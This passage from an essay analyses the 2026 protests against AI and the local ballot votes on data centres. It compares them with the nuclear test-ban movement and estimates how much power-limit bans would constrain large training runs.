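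A reader doubted that the group could grow enough by February 2029, the date forecasters at the AI Futures Project had given for AI that outperforms the best human experts. If marches started at 300 people in February 2026 and doubled in size every seven months, they would reach about 10,600 by then. Doubling every five months would produce about 44,000, still fewer than the French marches. Two crowd estimates, at least one of them from the organisers, are also very weak evidence of any exponential trend.

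The forecast also shows why campaigners put so much hope in a sudden trigger event. Even if the movement grows fast and steadily, it might not become a mass movement until the models it wants to prevent already exist.

Protest over AI seems even less developed in Germany. PauseAI's rally in Berlin in September 2026 was one of the first of its kind in the country, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026), an article on why worry about AI brings so few people onto the streets. It profiled Benjamin Schmidt, a 30-year-old who gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign. Schmidt had once believed that superintelligence was at least 50 years away and that other people would deal with it if it came. Many people who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast may still think this way, which would give them little reason to protest.

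### What the marchers wanted

Not all the protesters want a limit on training. The clearest demand for one came from Stop the AI Race, which marched from OpenAI's San Francisco office to Anthropic's in July. It asks the head of every major AI lab to commit publicly to pausing frontier model development if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same. The writer Robin Sloan says in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) that he joined because of this demand and that a march against AI in general would not have attracted him.

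The demand has the same form as the joint test ban that most Americans supported in the 1950s, and it addresses the objection that an American pause would simply help China. But a chief executive could agree to it and give up almost nothing, because nobody has to pause if one lab anywhere refuses or can't prove that it has stopped. Still, if the other labs ever did agree, campaigners could quote the chief executive's public promise.

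The London march of 5 December had much broader aims. Marchers went from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Some placards read "Stop AI before it stops us", but the organisers' page, Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage as concerns. It calls for regulation and democratic oversight and does not mention halting training. Kumar (2026), in *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం*, a report for Telugu readers in India, says the marchers were worried about jobs and inequality.

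PauseAI has treated this variety of motives as a strength. At the February march, which it organised with Pull The Plug and others, its global chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd that they disagreed about many things but had all concluded that AI should slow down. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, which reported the speech, described the mix as both a challenge and an opportunity.

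The Japanese petition of 1954 also united people with different aims, including fishmongers seeking compensation, but they all signed the same request for a ban on nuclear weapons. The AI protesters share a general aim more than a specific demand. If the British government protected copyright and restricted data centres, many of Pull The Plug's supporters might reasonably feel they had won, even though the next training run could go ahead as planned.

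Irreplaceable, the American group behind the October walkout, could have the same difficulty. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions launched it in August to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI". It has experienced organisers and a clear demand for a freeze, but one of the signs outside OpenAI read "Water For People, Not Data Centers", and a company can use less water without slowing its research.

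### Data centres on the ballot

Opposition to data centres is far more widespread than the street protests. In March 2026 Gallup asked Americans whether they would favour or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 71 per cent were opposed, including 48 per cent strongly, while 27 per cent were in favour, including 7 per cent strongly. In the same survey, 53 per cent opposed a nuclear power plant in their area. Opposition to a local nuclear plant has never exceeded 63 per cent in Gallup's polls since 2001.

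The measured level of opposition depends on how the pollster asks. A survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center that also ended in March found only 49 per cent opposed to new data centres nearby. Gallup's question mentioned AI and offered two answers in favour and two against, which may have pushed undecided people into taking a side. But opposition rose in the Annenberg surveys too, reaching 61 per cent of 1,320 adult citizens in June and July, according to the center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026).

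Voters acted on this opinion on 3 November 2026, when 41 local measures on data centres were on the ballot in ten states, by CNBC's count, as quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The side that wanted to limit data centres won 40 of them. It lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a plan to require a review of certain developments, including data centres. Bonatesta (2026) reports in the Ballotpedia newsletter *Voters favored limiting data center development* that voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres, including five full bans and twelve partial ones. In most of the other measures, voters presumably rejected proposals that would have helped data centres.

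Even so, 40 out of 41 overstates how united the country is. Such measures reach the ballot mostly in places where the subject is already contentious. Ohio had 21 of the 41 and Illinois had seven, together more than two-thirds. Some of the Illinois measures were only advisory.

Data centres also became an issue in Ohio's Senate race. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that the Democrat Sherrod Brown made them central to his campaign, called his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers", and beat him. In October a Bowling Green State University poll had found that 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new ones. Brown might have won without the issue, because Democrats did well across the country that night and even swept Texas, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*.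 But other candidates will probably copy a campaign that won, whether or not data centres were the reason. Senator Ed Markey was already warning technology executives to expect a large number of subpoenas.

These votes are the clearest sign so far that anger connected with AI can change an election or impose a real cost on companies. A town that bans data centres gives up jobs and tax revenue, and two-thirds of people who favour a local data centre mention economic benefits, above all jobs. A vote for a ban is therefore better evidence than a poll answer that the issue matters to people, just as giving up fish in 1954 was better evidence than signing a petition.

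Ballots on banning data centres show that the public can get new local laws passed, but they are weak evidence of whether people would punish a company that broke a limit on training.

### What the voters objected to

Most opponents of data centres cite the effects of the facilities rather than AI itself. In April, Gallup asked people to explain in their own words why they were for or against a local data centre. Half of the opponents mentioned its heavy use of resources, including 18 per cent who named water and 18 per cent who named energy. Sixteen per cent mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five mentioned effects on local life, such as traffic, and about the same share expected higher bills or other economic harm. Most of the remaining answers were concerns about AI itself.

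Among people who worried about the quality of the environment, 78 per cent opposed a local data centre, compared with 52 per cent of those who did not. After the November votes, Betz listed energy bills, land use and local control among the voters' concerns (*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, 2026).

The Annenberg surveys provide the strongest evidence that opinion on data centres is separate from opinion on AI. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in four months, while the share of people who said the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68 per cent. If fear of AI had caused the rise in opposition, demand for regulation should have grown too. At 68 per cent, that demand had plenty of room to rise, although it may already have been close to its ceiling.

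An optimist could answer that this doesn't matter much. Parents who worried about fallout in their children's milk in 1960 weren't experts on the arms race either, and campaigners such as Norman Cousins used that worry to interest them in disarmament. Electricity bills could interest people in AI in the same way. Bills arrive every month and show a specific amount, and people already know how to complain about them. PauseAI would find it much easier to recruit at a packed meeting about a data centre than to start a movement from nothing.

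But complaints about data centres are less closely tied to AI training than fallout was to nuclear testing. Every open-air nuclear test produced fallout, so the only way to keep it out of milk was to stop those tests. A company can address most complaints about data centres by paying for its own power station, recycling its cooling water and building further from houses. Most of the opponents in Gallup's survey would then have little to object to, and the movement could shrink as the American test-ban movement did after 1963, even though nuclear testing continued underground.

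### A ban in one town

Blocking a single data centre mostly moves the computing elsewhere. Training is particularly easy to move because users of a finished model can't tell where a company trained it. A ban in one Ohio town leaves the rest of the state open, and Ohio already has more than 200 operating data centres. The Soviet government similarly responded to the protests at Semipalatinsk by carrying out its last test in the Arctic.

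Some of the new bans would not even keep out a large training run. The Ohio towns of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury voted to ban data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. At the rate of 10 megawatts for 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a site just under that limit could hold about 25,000 of them. If the chips again achieved 40 per cent of their top speed, then

- 25,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 10^19 operations a second
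- 10^26 ÷ 10^19 = 10 million seconds, or about 116 days
- 10^25 ÷ 10^19 = 1 million seconds, or about 12 days

A company could therefore obey the ban and still complete a run of 10^26 operations in about four months, or sooner with newer chips. A run of 10^25, the lower threshold that Anthropic now recommends, would take less than two weeks.

One advantage of a power limit over a limit on operations is that outsiders can check it. The electricity company knows how much power a site can draw, and a large new connection is hard to hide. Voters in Conneaut also don't need to understand floating-point arithmetic to support a power limit. If many states adopted low limits, the biggest runs would become slower and more awkward, because companies would have to spread the work over several sites and connect them.

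Wider opposition could also leave companies short of computing power overall. Suppose a company plans ten data centres of equal size and voters block three. It finds new sites for two, but they open a year late. For that year the company has 70 per cent of the computing power it wanted, and afterwards 90 per cent. If it had meant to use 40 per cent of the original total for training and 60 per cent for serving customers, it could keep training intact during that year and have 30 per cent left for customers, half of what it had planned. Or it could cut training and serve customers as planned.

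The voters would have limited the total and left the company to divide it up. A company that feared falling behind its rivals might well protect training and raise prices instead. It could also make up the difference with better methods. If the computation needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a 30 per cent shortfall would delay the company by about four months.

A shortage might still cause a useful delay, and four months could be valuable if evaluators were in the middle of testing a dangerous model. But the delay would come whenever the sites happened to be late, whether or not evaluators needed the time, and it would affect careful and careless developers alike. A careful company that built in Ohio could lose more than a careless one that had already finished building in Texas.

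### Countries that worry less

Most of this evidence comes from the United States and Britain, and people in much of the world feel differently about AI. A Gallup survey of 37 countries found that optimism about AI outweighed concern overall, though worry was high in Western countries (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). When Gallup asked adults in 107 countries and areas to name their country's main problem, the leading answers were the economy, work, governance and safety, not technology (*The World's Most Important Problem*, 2026).

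This pattern helps campaigners in one respect. The leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are all American, and the American public, which has the most power over them, is among the most worried. Opponents of French testing lacked this advantage because France had few voters in the Pacific. American voters, employees and customers can put pressure on these companies directly, and the November ballots show that they can also put pressure on the politicians who decide where the companies build.

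But pressure that falls mainly on Western companies also gives them a good argument against it. They can say that a limit would let developers in countries where people worry less about AI take the lead, and that a blocked data centre will be built abroad instead. Americans may divide over this. In the AP-NORC survey, the parties largely agreed about human control but were further apart on how much priority the government should give to competition with other countries.

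Public pressure would be hardest to apply in China, whatever its people think of AI. Chinese citizens can't hold an Ohio-style local vote on a data centre or remove a national government that ignores them. A Chinese developer that broke a joint limit would have less to fear from the public than from its government, which might have approved the breach. Foreign customers could stop using the developer's models, but they would first have to believe it had broken the limit, and its largest market would probably be in China.

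If Americans learned that a Chinese company had secretly trained a model above an agreed size, their reaction might even weaken the limit, as happened after the Soviet nuclear tests of 1961. Many of the 64 per cent who think AI is moving too fast might want American companies to catch up.
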